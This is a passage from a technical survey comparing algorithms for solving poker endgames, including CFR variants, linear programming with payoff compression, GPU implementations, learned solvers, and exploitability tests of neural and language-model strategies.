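$$\min_{y'}\bigl[u(x,y')+\mu_2 d_2(y')\bigr]\;\ge\;\max_{x'}\bigl[u(x',y)-\mu_1 d_1(x')\bigr],$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the penalties. Without the penalties, the left side could never exceed the right. If the penalties range from zero to $\Omega_1$ and $\Omega_2$, the inequality implies

$$\mathrm{gap}(x,y)\le \mu_1\Omega_1+\mu_2\Omega_2 .$$

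Each iteration lowers one of the weights and adjusts the strategies so that the inequality still holds, which pushes the Nash gap towards zero. The standard version takes steps small enough that theory guarantees the inequality will hold. A more aggressive version takes large steps, checks the inequality after each one, and backtracks if it no longer holds.

Kroer and colleagues ran both versions and three forms of CFR on the Libratus rivers with pots of $2,100 and $3,750, with a target of 1 mbb for the sum of regrets. The first two rows below apply to both endgames, and the last two apply only to the $3,750 one. The gradient totals in the last two rows are the product of the other columns.

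| Solver | Iterations to 1 mbb | Gradients per iteration | Gradients to 1 mbb |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR+ | about 400 | 2 | about 800 |
| Excessive gap, aggressive | about 400 | 4 or more | about 1,800 |
| Excessive gap, cautious | about 3,000 | 3 | about 9,000 |
| Original CFR | about 3,000 | 2 | about 6,000 |

A gradient here lists what each of a player's sequences would earn against the opponent's current strategy. Computing one means going through tens of millions of payoffs, which took up most of the running time. CFR+ and the aggressive version of Kroer and colleagues' method need the same number of iterations, but CFR+ computes less than half as many gradients. Kroer and colleagues describe their method as within a factor of two of CFR+, although the rounded totals give a ratio of 2.25.

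The results might differ at much higher accuracy. CFR+ was starting to slow at the end of the $3,750 run, while the excessive gap technique is guaranteed to converge at a rate of at least $1/T$. Unlike CFR+, the technique also needs its starting weights tuned, and Kroer and colleagues say they put little effort into this. They suspected that better starting weights would have helped the cautious version, which was the slowest of the five solvers on the $2,100 endgame.

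### Costly mistakes and discounting, 2019

Brown and Sandholm modified CFR by changing how quickly it discounts earlier iterations. In their example with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000, CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations and linear CFR needs 970.

After the first iteration, the two reasonable actions have regret totals of 333,333 and 333,334. Let $p$ be the probability of playing the better one. Each further iteration of CFR+ lowers the worse action's total by $p$ and raises the better action's by $1-p$, so the difference between them grows by exactly 1. The sum of their squares hardly changes, because regret matching chooses $p$ in proportion to the totals. So when the worse action's total reaches zero, the better action's is about $\sqrt2\times 333{,}333\approx 471{,}400$. The difference is then also about 471,400, and since it grows by 1 per iteration, reaching it takes about 471,400 iterations.

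Linear CFR gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t$, so the difference grows by $t$ instead of 1. After $T$ iterations the difference is about $T(T+1)/2$, which reaches 471,400 when $T$ is about 970. If the mistake lost a hundred times as much, CFR+ would need a hundred times as many iterations and linear CFR only ten times as many.

In a river endgame, the costly mistake is often an all-in bet. CFR's starting strategy gives equal probability to each of the first player's four options on the short menu, so the player goes all-in a quarter of the time with every hand, including worthless ones. In the $500 endgame, that bet risks $19,750 to win $500. The resulting regrets can be many times the pot, while checking and making a small bet may differ in value by only a few dollars. The all-in bet in the $3,750 endgame is much smaller relative to the pot, so the early regrets that CFR has to overcome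 are also relatively smaller.

Brown and Sandholm ran their algorithms for 32,768 iterations on two turn and two river endgames. They also used five-card Goofspiel, in which both players bid for a prize by playing a card at the same time. Players probably can't make a terrible mistake in this game. Brown and Sandholm first strengthened CFR+ by weighting iteration $t$ by $t^2$ instead of the usual $t$ in the average strategy, so they compared their new methods with a stronger baseline than the published one.

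Linear CFR did especially well on the turn and river endgames with $500 pots, where it could be much faster than CFR+ over a run of reasonable length. It did poorly in Goofspiel and seemed to fall behind CFR+ in very long runs. Discounted CFR, which discounts early iterations less aggressively, matched or beat CFR+ in every game. Its exploitability was usually two or three times lower than that of CFR+, though there was essentially no difference in Goofspiel. Brown and Sandholm consider results between 100 and 1,000 iterations more important than those beyond 10,000, because users normally stop within that range.

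Linear CFR and CFR+'s reset of negative regret totals each helped separately, but combining them gave a solver that was worse than either linear CFR or CFR+. In discounted CFR, resetting negative totals worked about as well as halving them, except that exploitability occasionally spiked and took many iterations to come back down.

Pot size also mattered when regret matching was replaced with NormalHedge, a more elaborate rule for turning regrets into probabilities. Combined with discounted CFR, NormalHedge needed fewer iterations than regret matching on the two $500 endgames and more on the two with larger pots. But each iteration took five times as long, so it was slower on all four. Counting the latest iteration twice in linear CFR also helped only in the $500 endgames.

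These results fit the explanation about costly mistakes, but four endgames are a small sample, and they differ in the players' ranges and the cards as well as the pot size. A cleaner test would vary only the pot size and keep the cards and ranges fixed.

### Counting the states a solver visits

Iteration counts are even less useful for comparing sampled versions of CFR with full ones. Monte Carlo CFR follows only some of the possible cards and opponent actions in each iteration, so an iteration takes little computation but gives noisy estimates. For these solvers, Brown and Sandholm counted nodes touched, the number of game states the program visits, including the ends of hands.

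A discounted variant of Monte Carlo CFR multiplied all regrets and contributions to the average strategy by $n/(n+1)$ after every 10 million nodes, where $n$ is the number of such periods so far. It outperformed ordinary Monte Carlo CFR on average over 100 runs on each river, with the larger improvement in the $500 endgame. In earlier research, the two changes that define CFR+ had not improved Monte Carlo CFR, so an advantage when traversing the full game tree doesn't necessarily carry over to sampling.

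Node counts don't depend on the computer or on how well the program is written, so they are suitable for comparing two sampling methods. They are less suitable for comparing sampling with full sweeps, because the sorted-hand shortcut lets a full sweep cover each pair of hands with far less computation than visiting it separately.

### Compressing the payoff matrix, 2020

Linear programming had fallen out of use for large poker games because the software needed the whole payoff matrix $A$. Zhang and Sandholm found a way to give it a much smaller description. They write

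$$A=\hat A+UV^{\top},$$

where $U$, $V$ and the remainder $\hat A$ together have far fewer nonzero entries than $A$. The linear program then becomes

$$\max_{x,z,w}\;c^{\top}z\quad\text{subject to}\quad Bx=b,\;\;U^{\top}x=w,\;\;C^{\top}z\le Vw+\hat A^{\top}x,\;\;x\ge0.$$

The new variables $w$ hold intermediate sums, so the solver can work with the compressed pieces and never has to multiply them out.

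Poker payoffs compress well because hands have a fixed ranking. For example, if each player has eight possible hands, sorted from weakest to strongest, the second player's hand ranks higher in 28 pairings. If shared cards don't matter, the payoff for each of these pairings is the product of a number for the first player's hand, a number for the second's, and the money at stake. The first player's four weakest hands and the second player's four strongest form a square of 16 pairings, which eight numbers can describe. This leaves two triangles of six pairings each. Splitting each triangle the same way gives a square of four pairings, which takes four numbers, and two single pairings, which take two numbers each. The total is 24 numbers for 28 payoffs, but with 1,024 hands per player, the same method needs only 10,240 numbers for 523,776 payoffs.

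Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm compresses the payoff matrix without using any knowledge of poker. It starts from a randomly chosen row or column, searches for a multiplication pattern that cancels as many entries as possible, subtracts that pattern and repeats the process. Finding the best pattern is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and the algorithm uses good patterns that may not be the best. On their eight Libratus rivers, it reduced the number of nonzero entries by a factor of 52 to 80. *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* later attributed this reduction to a Kronecker-product structure, in which a larger table is made up of copies of a smaller one, each multiplied by a different amount. In poker, the table of which hand beats which recurs for every betting line that ends in a showdown.

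They then gave the compressed programs to Gurobi, a commercial solver, and compared two of its methods with a poker-specific version of discounted CFR. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the set of allowed solutions. The barrier method, an interior-point method, moves through the inside of that set in fewer steps that each take more computation. All the methods ran on a single processor core, and CFR ran for as long as the faster linear-programming method took, including compression time.

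The table shows two of the rivers, plus a small turn endgame that Zhang and Sandholm constructed themselves. Times for simplex and barrier exclude compression, which took 181 seconds for the $500 river and 68 seconds for the $3,750 river. The errors are Nash gaps.

| | $500 river | $3,750 river | Small turn endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 410 s, 0.00006 mbb | 21 s, 0.0002 mbb | 3,241 s, 0.00002 mbb |
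| Barrier | 1,584 s, 0.0006 mbb | 708 s, 0.008 mbb | 482 s, 0.003 mbb |
| Discounted CFR | 591 s, 0.26 mbb | 89 s, 0.49 mbb | 726 s, 0.001 mbb |
| Simplex without compression | unfinished after 3,600 s | 81 s, 0.0002 mbb | unfinished after 3,600 s |

On the $3,750 river, compressing and solving the program took 89 seconds, against 81 for solving the original, but compression cut Gurobi's memory use from about 2.1 gigabytes to 159 megabytes. On the $500 river, which has more than twice as many payoffs, compressing and solving took about ten minutes, while solving the original did not finish within an hour.

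Whether simplex or CFR did better on the rivers depends on the accuracy required. The simplex solutions were thousands of times more accurate, but CFR got below the usual target of 1 mbb on all eight rivers before its time ran out. Linear programming starts slowly because it has to compress the matrix and find a first valid solution before it can improve anything. Simplex is therefore the better choice for producing a reference answer to check other solvers against, while CFR suits a program that has to act within seconds.

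Gurobi's simplex method was between 4 and 34 times faster than its barrier method on the river endgames, but almost seven times slower on the turn endgame. The turn endgame is also unusual because half of the players' money is already in the pot, which leaves room for only one more bet or raise. With only one turn endgame, it is impossible to tell whether the extra card or the short betting caused the reversal.

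CFR also did much better there than on the river endgames, ending with a smaller error than barrier in the same total time. The code had been written for turn endgames, which probably explains part of this.

### How much of the speed comes from poker

Zhang and Sandholm's CFR program gained a factor of about 1,326 from poker shortcuts, but they estimate that it lost a factor of about 20 on rivers because its programmers had optimised it for the turn. These two factors can change which solver wins a comparison.

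On the $3,750 river, discounted CFR reached 0.49 mbb in 89 seconds. A program written for rivers might take 4 or 5 seconds. One with no poker shortcuts would be about 66 times (1,326/20) slower than the program tested and need around an hour and 40 minutes.

Another of their experiments gives a rough check on the slower figure. They ran general-purpose CFR on the same river with Libratus's longer list of bets. They stopped the runs after two hours and estimated by extrapolation that it would need 11,893 seconds to reach 0.51 mbb. That version has 2.3 times as many payoffs, so the equivalent time for the shorter list would be about 5,100 seconds, or 85 minutes, which is not far from an hour and 40 minutes.

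In that experiment, simplex solved the game in 295 seconds, about 40 times faster than general CFR. With the pot doubled, simplex took 54 seconds and general CFR took 3,350 seconds. Linear programming would probably be much slower than a CFR program written for rivers at an accuracy of half an mbb.

The general-purpose comparison is more relevant to someone choosing a solver for another kind of game, but its results still depend partly on poker. Gurobi could solve these programs so quickly because the ranking of poker hands made it possible to shrink the payoff matrix by a factor of more than 100. For a game with as many payoffs but no such ranking, the program might be too large for Gurobi to solve.

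### Graphics processors in 2026

Recent comparisons have mostly kept the CFR algorithms and changed how a computer runs them. In *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) rewrote CFR as a series of matrix operations, which graphics processors handle well. On their largest game, a version of Battleship, their version ran several thousand times faster than OpenSpiel's C++ version on an ordinary processor. On Kuhn poker it ran about 360 times slower, because starting each operation on a graphics processor takes time and a tiny game involves too little computation to make up for it. None of the seven games they tested was a hold'em endgame. They also acknowledge that comparing different types of processor isn't entirely fair.

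Kim and Sandholm's program became the baseline for GPU-CFR, by Li and Huang. Because a game's tree stays the same from one iteration to the next, GPU-CFR can arrange it in flat arrays, process all the branches at one depth together, and record the whole sequence of operations so that a single command replays an iteration. Across eight games on the same type of processor, GPU-CFR was 29.8 to 80.4 times faster than the baseline, with a median of 44.1. The "80x faster" in the paper's title matches the top of that range.

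The table shows the time per iteration for three of those games and for the $3,750 Libratus river, which Li and Huang tested separately.

| Game | States | GPU-CFR | Kim and Sandholm | GPU-CFR's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 54 | 0.113 ms | 9.06 ms | 80 times |
| River, 100 hands each | 137,415 | 0.210 ms | 9.64 ms | 46 times |
| Turn, 12 hands each | 433,610 | 0.397 ms | 11.89 ms | 30 times |
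| $3,750 Libratus river, full ranges | 36.1 million | 13.4 ms | 11.8 ms | none, 14 percent slower |

The figure of 80 comes from Kuhn poker. LiteEFG, using a single thread of an ordinary processor, runs that game about 14 times faster than GPU-CFR. The older graphics-processor code takes only slightly longer on a game with 36 million states than on one with 54 states, so nearly all of its time on the small games is overhead. GPU-CFR removes most of that overhead, but its advantage disappears on a full river, where there is enough work to keep the graphics processor busy. Li and Huang report this result and attribute it to the shape of the tree, in which almost all states are terminal.

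GPU-CFR was still much faster than LiteEFG on this endgame, completing 200 iterations in 3.2 seconds while LiteEFG took 46 minutes, 870 times as long. But the two programs ran different versions of CFR+. LiteEFG updates the players in turn, which usually converges faster per iteration. After 200 iterations, its strategy had an exploitability of 12.3 chips, compared with 77.2 for GPU-CFR. GPU-CFR needed up to 1,000 iterations to get below 12.3 chips, reaching 10.8 in 13.9 seconds. For strategies of similar quality, it was therefore closer to 200 times as fast.

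None of these runs came close to solving the endgame. If a chip is a dollar, 10.8 chips is about 108 mbb, roughly a hundred times the usual target of 1 mbb. The runs measured how fast the programs complete iterations, but not how long they would take to reach that target.

On the small river, Li and Huang measured how long each program took to reach a given level of exploitability. GPU-CFR reached three successively stricter levels 24, 32 and 36 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's older graphics-processor program. The same compiled code running on eight ordinary processor threads also beat the older program, reaching the strictest level in 4.1 seconds instead of 23.4. Much of the gain therefore comes from the way GPU-CFR stores the game, which doesn't require a graphics processor.

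These times leave out the setup. For the $3,750 river, GPU-CFR took 166 seconds to read the game file and another 125 to prepare the solver, about 20 times as long as the 1,000 iterations themselves. A researcher who solves the same tree repeatedly with different ranges only has to do this setup once. Li and Huang measured 100 solves in about 27 minutes with a reused tree, and estimate over eight hours if the program repeated the setup each time. A poker program with only seconds to act in a new situation would need a much faster way to build the tree.

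Poker-specific programs are closer to that use. Li and Huang's *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) compares a new solver for ordinary processors with PokerRL, an open-source poker program that evaluates whole ranges at once. Both solved a river with 93 betting positions, the same number as in the $500 Libratus endgame with the short menu. In equal time, the new solver's exploitability fell to about one-seventh of PokerRL's. The researchers switched off the new solver's hand grouping and its pruning, which skips unpromising branches, because PokerRL offers neither.

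The order of updates can also change which version of CFR performs best. In the GPU-CFR study, Li and Huang ran four versions on the small river for 1,000 iterations each. Discounted CFR had the lowest exploitability when the players updated in turn, while predictive CFR+, which uses a prediction of the next regrets, had the lowest when they updated simultaneously. Updating in turn takes about twice as much computation per iteration, but it lowered discounted CFR's exploitability by a factor of 50.

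## Endgames as exact tests for learned strategies

Researchers can also use a river endgame to evaluate a strategy that did not come from a solver, such as one produced by a neural network. They record the network's action probabilities at every information set and compute the best response as usual. The result doesn't depend on how the network produced its strategy.

When a game is too large for an exact test, researchers use matches instead. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* reports the exploitability of neural versions of CFR on eight standard research games. For flop hold'em, which stops after the flop betting but is still very large, it reports only average winnings over 20,000 hands against five rule-based programs. The best version won 11.6 chips a hand, but its exploitability is unknown.

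### ReBeL's turn endgame

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes ReBeL, a program that learns no-limit hold'em by playing against itself. Its neural network takes the public cards, the pot and both players' ranges, and estimates what each private hand is worth. ReBeL solves the current betting round with CFR and uses these estimates instead of solving the later rounds.

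To measure exploitability, the researchers made a version of hold'em in which both players automatically check or call until the turn. All 1,128 possible hands are therefore equally likely at that point, and the ranges need no blueprint. The cards, stacks and bet sizes varied during training. For the test, they fixed the stacks at $20,000, the bet sizes at their standard values and the public cards at 3♠ 7♥ 10♦ K♠.

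ReBeL's strategy was about as exploitable as the result of running 125 iterations of CFR on the entire endgame. Leading poker programs typically run 100 to 1,000 iterations, so 125 is near the low end. A network trained on randomly generated ranges, instead of ranges from ReBeL's own play, did far worse. The test used only one board. ReBeL could not have done well just by memorising it, since training covered many boards, but the result doesn't show how much exploitability varies between boards.

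For full no-limit hold'em, the evidence again came from matches. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. It also beat local best response, a program designed to find weaknesses in other programs, by 881 mbb per hand. A true best response can't lose on average when the players alternate seats, because an equilibrium strategy would at least break even. Local best response was therefore far from a true best response, and the match provides little evidence about ReBeL's exploitability.

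### Training on one river or on many

CFR normally starts every river from scratch, although similar rivers have similar solutions. In *Learning not to Regret*, Sychrovský and colleagues trained networks to use this similarity. They drew the five public cards at random and generated ranges with a method from DeepStack, a 2017 poker program. Each player's stack was 100 times their share of the pot. The networks handled only the first decision of the river betting, and 1,000 iterations of CFR+ computed the play for the rest of the hand at every step.

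One network outputs a strategy directly. The other predicts the next regrets $p^t$, which the solver adds to the running totals before regret matching:

$$\sigma^t(a)\propto\max\bigl(R^{t-1}(a)+p^t(a),\,0\bigr).$$

In the earlier fold-call-raise example, the totals after one round were −50, +10 and +40. Adding a prediction of +20, +80 and −20 would change them to −30, +90 and +20, so in the second round the solver would call 82 percent of the time instead of raising 80 percent of the time. The network's predictions are bounded, so even bad ones can't prevent the average regret from shrinking to zero. The network that outputs a strategy directly has no such guarantee.

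The table shows the average number of steps needed on randomly drawn rivers. The errors are one player's exploitability, converted here to a percentage of the pot.

| Error | Regret matching | Predictive regret matching, no network | Network outputs strategy | Network predicts regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 128 | 158 | 18 | 16 |
| 3% | 212 | 261 | 41 | 26 |
| 1% | 615 | 793 | 157 | 118 |

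The "more than tenfold improvements" reported in the paper's abstract mostly apply to the loosest target, which both networks reached with their first guess. For the other three targets, regret matching needed 5 to 8 times as many steps as the regret-predicting network. Even the strictest target, 1 percent of the pot, is loose by the standards of solver comparisons, since it equals 50 mbb for a $500 pot.

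The time savings were larger at one level of exploitability, which regret matching took about 26 minutes to reach and the regret-predicting network reached in one. Training the network took two days, so it would save time overall only after solving about 115 rivers to that accuracy.

Sychrovský and colleagues got near-exact results when they trained and tested networks on the same fixed river, but this showed only that a network can learn the solution to one game, which a solver could have stored. The randomly drawn rivers test general learning better because a new draw will almost never repeat a training game. There are about 2.6 million sets of five public cards, and the ranges vary continuously.

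Success on newly drawn situations still depends on how the researchers generate them. Brown and colleagues argue that most randomly generated ranges would never come up in actual play, and compare learning from them to learning Go from randomly placed stones. DeepStack's generator used expert knowledge to make its ranges more realistic. Testing the trained networks on the Libratus ranges would show whether they were realistic enough.

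The 2023 comparison also lacked the strongest solvers. *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* (Sychrovský, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) included CFR+ and discounted CFR, and used the learned solver for both players throughout the river. Stacks were only nine times each player's share of the pot. The regret-predicting solver needed 44 steps to reach an average exploitability of 2.5 percent of the pot, compared with 54 for CFR+ and 73 for discounted CFR. The solver that directly outputs strategies improved fastest at first but had not reached this level after 512 steps.

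An ordinary step took roughly 10 milliseconds and a learned step about three times as long, so the 44 learned steps took about 1.3 seconds, while CFR+ needed little more than half a second. The researchers expect the learned solver to be more useful when every step also requires a slow neural-network estimate, as in ReBeL. Based on these timings, it would be faster than CFR+ if each estimate took more than about 80 milliseconds.

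### Games unlike the training games

Both studies tested their solvers outside the training distribution only on three-by-three matrix games with random payoffs, after training them on variants of rock-paper-scissors. The solver that outputs strategies directly got much worse on these games in both studies. The solver that predicts regrets still beat ordinary regret matching in the 2023 study, but in the 2025 study it was slower than the general-purpose solvers. It is guaranteed to converge eventually, but not necessarily quickly.

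One river result suggests that small changes can matter too. In the fixed-river test, the researchers calculated the rest of the hand with ten times as many CFR+ iterations as in training. This made the regret-predicting network's inputs more accurate, but its performance dropped suddenly. The researchers suspect that its strategy is very sensitive to small prediction errors when the running regrets are close to zero. A more useful test for poker would change the stacks or the betting menu and measure how much of the speed-up remains.

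### Squeezing a solution into a small tree

Wang and colleagues used exact exploitability to measure how much a strategy loses when they simplify it. They solved the two Libratus rivers with their own betting trees to an exploitability of about 0.01 mbb, then trained small decision trees to imitate the solutions.

At each branching point, a tree uses summaries of the situation, such as the strength of a hand against the opponent's range, to divide probability among three branches. After four levels, each of the 81 endpoints is labelled with a single action. If the endpoints labelled "bet" together receive 30 percent of the probability, the player bets 30 percent of the time. The "soft" trees can use every summary, while the "hard" trees use only five at each branching point so that a person can follow the tree.

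| River and tree | Average difference in action frequencies | Loss to the solver's strategy | Exploitability | Exploitability, % of pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500, soft | 0.012 | 1.9 mbb | 6.7 mbb | 0.13 |
| $500, hard | 0.038 | 7.7 mbb | 17.2 mbb | 0.34 |
| $3,750, soft | 0.027 | 25.9 mbb | 55.0 mbb | 0.15 |
| $3,750, hard | 0.060 | 55.0 mbb | 133.0 mbb | 0.35 |

Making the trees readable costs about 0.21 percent of the pot on both rivers. The researchers also trained Deep CFR, which uses neural networks to approximate CFR, on the same games. After 800 iterations, its exploitability was 43.1 mbb on the smaller pot and 133.5 mbb on the larger one. The hard tree was much less exploitable than Deep CFR on the smaller pot and practically equal on the larger one, though Deep CFR might have improved with more training.

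The researchers trained the trees on these two rivers, then used exploitability on the same rivers to fine-tune and select them. The results therefore measure how well a small tree can represent a known solution, not how it would play on a third river.

### Agreement with a solver is a different measure

Wang and colleagues also gave rules from their trees to language models and asked them to predict a solver's action frequencies for hands on the flop and turn. With the rules, the average difference from the solver across eight model configurations fell from 0.211 to 0.100, and the models' most likely action matched the solver's 76.1 percent of the time, up from 57.2 percent. The averages exclude answers the researchers' software could not read, and one configuration had only 15 usable answers out of 100 with the rules.

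These scores are reasonable measures of whether a model has learned the solver's strategy, but they are poor substitutes for exploitability because a game can have several equilibria. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player never bets, and calls with a queen one third of the time. In another, the first player always bets with a king, bluffs with a jack one third of the time, and calls with a queen two thirds of the time. Suppose the solver found the first equilibrium. The table grades three strategies against it, averaging over the first player's six decision points.

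| First player's strategy | Most likely action matches | Average difference | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver's equilibrium | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| The other equilibrium | 4 of 6 | 0.28 | 0 |
| The solver's equilibrium, but always folding a queen to a bet | 6 of 6 | 0.06 | 1/9 of a chip |

The last strategy scores almost perfectly on both measures of agreement, but the second player can now bluff with every jack, which reduces the average loss with that card from 1 chip to half a chip. The second player wins one sixth of a chip less with a king, because queens no longer call. Each card comes up a third of the time, so the second player's net gain is $(\tfrac12-\tfrac16)/3=\tfrac19$ of a chip per hand, twice what the first player loses per hand in equilibrium.

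Poker endgames can have several equilibria. Brown and colleagues note that separate runs of their algorithm may converge to different ones, which give individual hands different values even though the value of the whole game is the same. Two solvers could therefore assign different values to the same hand without either being exploitable. Averages over decision points also give a situation that almost never arises the same weight as a common one.

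Winnings against a solver have a different limitation, because the solver's fixed strategy may not exploit a player's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an equilibrium opponent, but loses every game to someone who notices and plays paper. On the two Libratus rivers, the trees' exploitability was 2.1 to 3.5 times their loss to the solver's fixed strategy.

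### Language models on full hands

Two recent tests of language-model players measure winnings over full hands. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands against a strong program from the poker-training company where they work. Their statistical correction for luck cuts the number of hands required by a factor of ten. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb per hand. *PokerSkill* (2026) uses the same opponent for all its tests, partly because other opponents lack this correction and, by the paper's estimate, would require about 30 times as many hands.

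Provost and colleagues note that their benchmark detects actions that lose money against an equilibrium player, but not actions chosen with the wrong frequency. For example, GPT-5.3 re-raises before the flop only with its very best hands. An observant human would start folding to those raises, but the equilibrium player never adapts to its opponent. The researchers therefore consider the language models "likely highly exploitable", though they did not measure how exploitable.

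Researchers could get that number from a river endgame at a manageable cost. On the $500 Libratus river with the short menu, each player has 16 decision points per hand, so a full pair of strategies requires about 33,000 answers. The small river that Li and Huang used for timing, with 100 hands per player and no raises, requires 600. Claude Opus 4.6 cost Provost and colleagues about 6.5 cents per hand. If each answer cost as much as a full hand, the small river would cost about $40 and the Libratus river about $2,200. The model would have to output its probabilities, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and a researcher would still need to check that it plays according to them.

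## Whether the rankings hold on other games and earlier rounds

On the Libratus endgames, discounted CFR usually finished with a half to a third of the error of CFR+. The two were level on Goofspiel in 2019, which was an early reason to doubt that discounted CFR is faster in general. A comparison on 18 games a year later gave a much stronger reason.

### How predictive CFR+ works

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, ran that comparison to test a new solver, predictive CFR+. It keeps the same running totals as CFR+, but before it chooses a strategy, it guesses that the next loss will resemble the last one (a loss is a payoff with the sign reversed). If $r^t(a)$ is the regret for action $a$ in iteration $t$, then

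$$R^{t}(a)=\max\bigl(R^{t-1}(a)+r^t(a),\,0\bigr),\qquad \sigma^{t+1}(a)\propto\max\bigl(R^{t}(a)+r^{t}(a),\,0\bigr).$$

The latest regret counts twice in the next strategy, but the second copy never enters the running total.

In the earlier example of a player who can fold, call or raise, the CFR+ totals after two rounds were 20, 90 and 20, so CFR+ folds 15 percent of the time, calls 69 percent and raises 15 percent. The second round's regrets were +20, +80 and −20. Predictive CFR+ adds these to the totals again to get 40, 170 and 0, so it folds 19 percent of the time, calls 81 percent and never raises. If raising loses $40 again in the third round, predictive CFR+ earns $49 on average and CFR+ earns $35. If the opponent switches back and raising is worth $90, predictive CFR+ still earns $49, but CFR+ earns $55.

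The guarantee depends on the quality of the guesses in the same way. If $p^t$ is the vector of predicted regrets, the total regret at an information set after $T$ iterations is at most

$$\sqrt{2}\,\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert r^t-p^t\rVert^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

The bound shrinks no faster than that of ordinary CFR if the guesses never improve, because the sum then grows in proportion to $T$. If the errors shrink quickly enough for the sum to stay finite, average regret falls in proportion to $1/T$. Making the guess takes almost no computation, so it is fair to compare predictive CFR+ with CFR+ and discounted CFR by iteration count.

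### The comparison on 18 games

Seven of the 18 games were forms of poker. The others included Battleship and a pursuit game in which an attacker crosses a graph towards one of three targets while a defender moves two patrols. The river endgame was the $3,750 endgame from Libratus, with the long list of bet sizes that Kroer and colleagues had used.

| Game | Versions | Source of the hidden information | Predictive CFR+ against the other solvers |
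|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | 2 | players place their own ships | far ahead |
| Pursuit game | 3 | players choose their own moves | far ahead |
| Goofspiel | 4 | players choose their own bids | clearly ahead |
| 2-by-2 matrix game | 1 | players choose at the same time | far ahead |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | the deal | ahead |
| Leduc hold'em | 4 | the deal | behind discounted CFR with 13 ranks |
| River endgame | 1 | the deal | level with CFR+, behind discounted CFR |
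| Liar's dice | 1 | a roll of the dice | level with discounted CFR |

On Battleship and the pursuit game, predictive CFR+ had a Nash gap a thousand to a million times smaller than the other solvers' after 500 iterations, and about ten billion times smaller after 2,000. On Goofspiel, its gap was 3 to 10 times smaller.

The ranking of the older algorithms also changed. Discounted CFR beat CFR+ on the larger poker games but matched it or did worse on the other games. Farina and colleagues found that the $t^2$ weighting Brown and Sandholm had used to strengthen CFR+ improved results on poker and Liar's dice but worsened them on all the other games.

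They explain the pattern by how predictable each game's losses are. On Battleship and the pursuit game, the predictions quickly became extremely accurate. The average error was around 10^-5 on Goofspiel and around 10^-3 on the river endgame. These errors fit the theory, but they are not strictly comparable across games, because the size of a loss depends on the game's payoffs and on how likely play is to reach each information set. The errors also don't explain why the river is harder to predict.

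After considering several explanations, Farina and colleagues conjecture that prediction helps less when chance hands out the private information, as in a deal or a roll, than when players create it themselves. Kuhn poker doesn't fit this pattern, although it is so small that predictive methods were already known to solve it easily. Size doesn't explain the results on the river endgame and Liar's dice, since neither was among the largest games in the set. Both have many endings for each decision point, but so does a version of the pursuit game on which prediction helped enormously. The amount of hidden information doesn't separate the games either, because Battleship also has plenty.

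They concluded that researchers need to test solvers on games other than poker. A researcher who tested only on the river endgame would have taken predictive CFR+ for a minor variant of CFR+ and missed its advantage on most of the other games.

### Solver rankings in 2025 and 2026

The split has mostly persisted. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, November 2026) compared six solvers on 15 games. Discounted CFR+, which combines discounting with the reset of negative totals, was still the fastest on the no-limit hold'em subgames. The paper describes predictive CFR+ as the best performer on most standard games outside poker. Predictive CFR+ is also the solver used in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board. The hidden information in that game comes from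 the players' own moves, so the choice of solver is consistent with the 2020 conjecture.

*Faster Game Solving via Asymmetry of Step Sizes* (2025) presents a version of predictive CFR+ that gives the prediction less weight than the observed regrets. Nguyen and colleagues halve the prediction. In the fold-call-raise example, this would make the adjusted totals 30, 130 and 10, so the player would still raise 6 percent of the time. The halved version reached target levels of exploitability sooner than full prediction in most comparisons. It also has a proven $1/T$ convergence rate in matrix games when players update in turn, which nobody has shown for full prediction.

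*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) tests four solvers on a 3-by-3 matrix game, Liar's dice, Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel and Battleship. No solver was best on all six. At very high accuracy, most of the others overtook discounted CFR, which kept a slight edge only on Leduc hold'em, and only in the comparison of average strategies. Discounted CFR's advantage on poker is therefore still visible, but much smaller than in the 2020 river results.

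They also offer a second explanation for the weakness of predictive CFR+ on poker. Its running totals can shrink, and small totals make a strategy unstable. With totals of 2 and 1, new regrets of −1 and +1 reverse the strategy from two-thirds on one action to two-thirds on the other. With totals of 200 and 100, the same regrets barely change it. An unstable strategy is harder to predict, so both players' predictions get worse. Zhang and colleagues designed a version whose totals cannot shrink in this way. Nguyen and colleagues included a form of it among their six solvers, and discounted CFR+ still performed best on the hold'em subgames, so instability is probably not the whole explanation.

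Discounting can also help outside poker. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested solvers on random 10-by-10 matrix games, Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Liar's dice and Goofspiel. Its solvers pull each strategy towards a reference strategy and adjust the strength of the pull during the run. On the matrix games, the discounted versions beat those based on CFR+'s update rule. The paper's method was the best on every multi-step game except Liar's dice. Liar's dice was the largest game in the set, yet every form of CFR came close to an exact equilibrium within 20 iterations. Ren and colleagues attribute this to an equilibrium in which neither player needs to mix. Results on such a game are little guide to how a solver would handle poker, where bluffing frequencies matter.

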